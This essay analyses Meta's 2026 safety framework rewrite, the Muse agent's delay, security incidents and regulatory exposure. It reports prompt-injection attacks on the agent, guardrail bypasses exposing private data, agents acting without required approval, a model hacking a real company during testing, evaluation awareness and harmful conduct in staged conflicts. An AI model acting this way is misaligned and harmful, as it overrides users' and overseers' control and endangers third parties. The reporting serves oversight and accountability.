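If nobody can make a model safe, "stop until you have mitigated the risk" and "continue only if you have mitigated the risk" both require a company to stop developing it. Meta practically concedes this when it says that protecting a critical model would mean restricting access to its weights so tightly that the security would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development". A company that follows its own security rules would therefore have to stop most of the work, regardless of the wording in the table.

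METR defines a condition for halting development as a commitment to halt if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has appropriate mitigations ready. METR published its count before Meta's rewrite, but Meta's new text still meets that definition. The new text also resembles OpenAI's policy, one of the eight METR counted, which requires safeguards during development for a model at OpenAI's critical level.

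Meta's conditional pause survives in substance, but in a weaker form. The company no longer promises to halt on suspicion, and its old promise to "Stop development" was much easier to check. A plain rule matters most when the people applying it are under pressure, because it leaves them less to interpret. In 2025, an employee who saw training continue on a critical model could have quoted "Stop development" from the company's policy. Now that employee would have to argue about what "acceptable" means, probably with the executive who had judged the risk acceptable.

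Published criticism of Meta's policy has mostly concerned the 2025 version, and the rewrite seems to have received little outside scrutiny. Meta still uses the rewrite, and judged a new model by it in July. It introduced another model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Muse Wonder went through an assessment on the same scale. Meta does not appear to have published a later version of the framework, but it has promised to update it at least once a year, so the next version is due by April 2027.

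### A rule for one company

Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, called Zuckerberg an accelerationist and described Meta's new models as the end of any hope of pacing the frontier. Meta's framework could still force the company to stop training a model. This fits Zuckerberg's position, because the framework binds only Meta and he accepts that a lab should hold back its own model when it sees a problem. The framework turns that general advice into tests, levels and named decision-makers. It is more demanding than his remarks to NBC because it requires staff to look for problems.

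Meta's framework fits less well with Zuckerberg's view that a lab must let its AI work on improving itself or fall behind. The framework treats AI progress that is too fast for Meta's testing as a possible cause of catastrophe. If that happened at Meta, its staff would have to slow down until the tests caught up, and by Zuckerberg's account rivals would overtake the company in the meantime. The framework doesn't solve this problem, and a policy for one company probably can't.

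The 2026 changes make Meta more likely to lose ground to rivals by following its framework. Under the earlier "uniquely enable" test, Meta would have stopped only for a danger that no other model presented, so it could seldom have fallen behind a rival with an equally dangerous product. The new test can require Meta to hold back a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum associates this handicap with fixed baselines. The more seriously Meta takes its framework, the stronger its commercial reason to want the same rules for every lab. Zuckerberg told NBC that this kind of industry-wide coordination was unnecessary.

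## What has Meta done when safety and speed conflicted?

In September, Zuckerberg argued that a lab can slow down by itself, and cited Meta's decision to hold back Muse, its personal agent, for several months. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, as quoted in Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Muse sends emails and books travel for its users, so its mistakes can cost people money or expose their private messages. If rivals catch up as fast as he says, the delay hurt Meta's competitive position.

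### How long Meta held back Muse

Almost everything known about the delay comes from Meta. Vishal Shah, a vice president of AI products, told Katie Paul of Reuters on launch day, 8 September 2026, that the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work had let Muse "hit the minimum bar" for release. It is unclear whether Meta had planned to launch in April or decided that month to wait. If it had planned an April launch, the delay lasted roughly four to five months.

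Press reports from the spring fit poorly with an April launch. The Information reported that Meta wanted to begin internal testing of the agent, then code-named Hatch, by the end of June. In May, Digital Today reported that Meta was still working on the agent's memory and on when it should act without being asked. But Tarek Sheasha, a Meta vice president, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that staff had used Muse since early 2026. Perhaps a few engineers had an early version and the June date was for a wider test.

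Muse may also have been late because it didn't work well enough. In July, Zuckerberg told staff that agent development had not accelerated as Meta expected over the previous four months, according to The Decoder. Nobody outside Meta appears to have confirmed that safety was the main reason for the delay.

Meta's test results make the safety explanation plausible. An agent that reads email is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page and the agent obeys them. In April, Meta reported that such attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against its new model, Muse Spark, on the AgentDojo test. The rate was 2% for OpenAI's model and 0.2% for Anthropic's. By July, Meta had cut its rate to 0.7% with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1.

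If each attack succeeds independently, an agent that reads 20 hostile messages has about a 92% chance of obeying at least one at the April rate and about a 13% chance at the July rate. Real attacks aren't independent, but Meta still had a strong reason not to connect the April model to anyone's inbox.

Meta also hired three founders of the AI security company Virtue AI, including Dawn Song, as it tried to strengthen the security of its agents, according to Axios' June report *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

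Meta designed the finished system on the assumption that somebody will eventually trick the agent. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. Sheasha explains that the agent works in a sealed part of this machine and never receives real passwords. A separate program, Sentinel, controls the agent's access to the outside world. It allows an action, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta tries to limit these requests because people who get them constantly start approving them without reading.

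### What the extra months achieved

Staff were still finding serious faults just before the launch. *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of a report in The Information, describes an agent that changed the password on an employee's health-tracking account on its own and sent an email it had been told to get approved first. Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, got it to reveal a password by emailing the account it could read. Paul reported that in launch week an agent got around its guardrails and exposed an employee's private iCloud photos. Meta did not comment on the incidents in launch week.

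Outsiders found more after the launch:

- On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in the Mac app that let malicious software already on the computer take over the agent. Meta fixed it within a day, Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reported.
- Later that week, it emerged that another researcher had found a way into a user's virtual machine. Meta added a clearer warning to the product, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).
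- In November, researchers described a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats, as reported by Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*.

New software always has bugs, and Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 to report them, which is a good way to find them. Wardle's attack also worked only on a computer that was already infected. The November attack is more worrying because it used hostile web pages, which Meta designed the system to withstand. Meta seems to have done real safety work during the delay and then launched with little margin for error.

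The delay affected a product but not development. While Muse was on hold, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July and announced version 1.2 in August. It also announced Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. Version 1.3 came out on 2 September. That day, Alexandr Wang told Axios that Meta had increased its spending on safety but that "we have not yet had to pause" (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Meta also delayed the longest-reasoning version of 1.3 for additional safety testing.

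So Muse is good evidence that Meta will delay a launch when it sees a fault that would embarrass it in front of customers, but much weaker evidence that it would stop training a model.

### Avocado was late for a different reason

In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported another delay at Meta. The company had put off a model code-named Avocado from March to at least May, after it fell short of the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. As far as anyone has reported, the delay had nothing to do with safety. In response to the article, Meta said the model would be good and would show how quickly the company was improving. It released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April, sooner than the newspaper had expected.

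Companies often delay products because they aren't good enough, so a delay alone is little evidence of how much a company values safety. Avocado's delay still partly supports Zuckerberg's case. Meta accepted it in a fierce race because a weak model would have hurt the company's reputation, and he expects a badly aligned model to do the same.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model that Meta judged under its rewritten framework. Meta described its safety work in a post on release day, but the full safety report is dated 28 April, 20 days later. The company has since reported on two more versions. For Muse Spark Contemplating, which has several agents work on a problem together, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* kept the risk levels of the original model. Muse Spark 1.1 moved up in cybersecurity:

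| Danger | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High before mitigation; moderate or lower after | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out before mitigation; moderate or lower after |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

In April, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would help people make biological or chemical weapons if released without safeguards. The model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta's framework required safeguards before release, so the company trained the model to refuse dangerous questions and added monitoring for persistent misuse. It then released the model because it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

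But Meta postponed part of the assessment. It wrote that Muse Spark might also help highly skilled people develop new biological weapons, and that it would examine this risk fully when a future deployment required it. Meta's reason for waiting was that the model was available only through Meta's own products, which limited how people could use it.

Meta's main results, with two rival models as tested in July, were:

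| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous biology questions | 98.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% | 69.2% |
| Solves hacking puzzles at the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Completes a long simulated cyberattack | 0% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 26.0% |
| Stays honest under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| Acts harmfully in staged conflicts with the people it works for | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

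The 47.7% in the last row is just under the 50% limit that Meta suggests for this test in its framework. Meta rated loss of control as moderate or lower mainly because the model lacked the skill to do much damage. It won a medal in only 15.8% of a set of machine-learning competitions, while Meta considers 60% a sign that a model could automate important parts of AI research. The rating was reasonable in April, but a lack of skill becomes less reassuring as models improve. The fall from 47.7% to 1.1% by July suggests that Meta could have set a much stricter limit.

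Two outside organizations tested Muse Spark. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model reliably handled single, well-known attack techniques but could not yet combine them into a complete attack. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning the model often recognized that it was being tested.

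A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Meta followed up and found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to release the model. The model's output raised the possibility of a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% of samples from Meta's private tests, which makes the private results more trustworthy. Meta conceded that it could not rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

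### A test that reached a real company

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 almost never completed a full attack in simulation, yet it broke into a real company. Mann broke the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter who said the model had reached the internet during a test and changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a configuration error had given the model internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had found their own way out in July.

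In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the company that had assessed Muse Spark's hacking skills. The error explains how the model got online, but Meta also said the model then exploited a security vulnerability in someone else's system. The model either did not identify the target as real or did so and attacked it anyway.

The admission came a day after Meta launched its first coding agent, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Five days later, Zuckerberg published his August essay. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) gave no details of the hack but quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who cited the hack in calling for a pause.

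The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable in a letter and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Meta's case supports the request for disclosure rules, because the public first heard of the hack from unnamed sources.

Gizmodo described an earlier incident inside Meta in which an AI agent posted bad technical advice under an engineer's name. A colleague followed it, and for about two hours employees could see sensitive company and user data they had no clearance for. Meta kept moving fast even as major technical and security incidents increased. Paul reported that by September they were up 40% from a year earlier, because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents.

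### What California can enforce

A company's own framework is only a promise unless somebody can punish the company for breaking it. In California, the attorney general can do so under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must:

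- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

Meta called the law a positive step when it passed. The law bears directly on the April 2026 rewrite, which replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". That looks like a material change, and Meta publicly justified it with a general claim of greater rigour. The law also raises a question about the Muse Spark report, because the full version came 20 days after the model. Whether the release-day post satisfied the law depends on what it contained and on how much computing power Muse Spark took, a figure Meta does not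 appear to have published.

The law probably didn't require anyone to report the August hack, because a model that hacks a company without hurting anyone would usually fall outside its definition of a critical safety incident. That definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

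The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Meta took in that much revenue about every two minutes from July to September. The fine isn't the only deterrent, because a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But the law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. That may be part of why Meta softened its wording three months after the law took effect, though Meta hasn't said so.

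### Europe's code and Meta's refusal

The EU can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is another conditional pause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

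Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The code also covers copyright, so Meta wasn't necessarily rejecting its safety rules. But Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

The Act still applies to Meta, which must show some other way that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a model off the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $6 billion based on Meta's 2025 sales. These penalties are a serious threat for models Meta offers in Europe, but less so for a product like Muse, which launched only in the United States.

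### Money in state elections

Meta is also trying to influence who writes the next laws. It set up political groups in 2025 to support state candidates who favour the AI industry, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that it was preparing to spend $65 million. Meta says inconsistent state rules would hold back American innovation.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, since fifty different sets of rules would burden even a company that wanted regulation. It would be more convincing if Meta were putting similar effort into a strong federal law. Without one, state laws such as SB 53 are the main US rules that could hold Meta to its framework, and the spending is aimed at the legislatures that pass them.

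Anthropic also spends money on politics, and in February it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Both companies are buying influence, but Anthropic's money supports the kind of rules that would also apply to Anthropic. Zuckerberg's case for letting each lab set its own pace relies partly on legal liability, so it matters whether Meta's political groups help elect people who would weaken that liability.

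### Who gets to look inside

Outside evaluators could find out whether Meta follows its framework without waiting for a lawsuit. Meta already uses outside testers, as Zuckerberg claims, including Apollo and Irregular. But both tested a particular model, so they wouldn't necessarily know if Meta trained a dangerous model and never released it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI named four organizations, including METR and Apollo, whose assessors would work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

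Meta does not appear to have announced anything comparable. In September it signed the White House accord, which mentions outside evaluators but is only morally binding. Embedded evaluators would be a small burden on Meta and would not slow its rivals or require a treaty. Zuckerberg has praised outside testing and says labs should act without waiting for one another, so by his own reasoning Meta should embed evaluators.

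### Meta's marks

Two independent organizations have graded Meta alongside its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Meta a D overall, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind. A panel of eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, such as testing, safety frameworks and plans for controlling much more capable systems. No company got better than a D for those plans.

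The panel worked mainly from public documents and a questionnaire, which Meta did not return, so some of Meta's low mark may reflect the missing answers rather than bad practice. The institute campaigns for a pause, although the experts assigned the grades. The index came out before Muse Spark and the new framework, so it doesn't cover the detailed safety reports Meta has published since, or the August hack.

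SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Meta 22%, behind Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI at 33% but slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. Meta's framework did relatively well because it started from specific catastrophes and worked backward. SaferAI graded the 2025 version of the framework, which still included an instruction to stop development.
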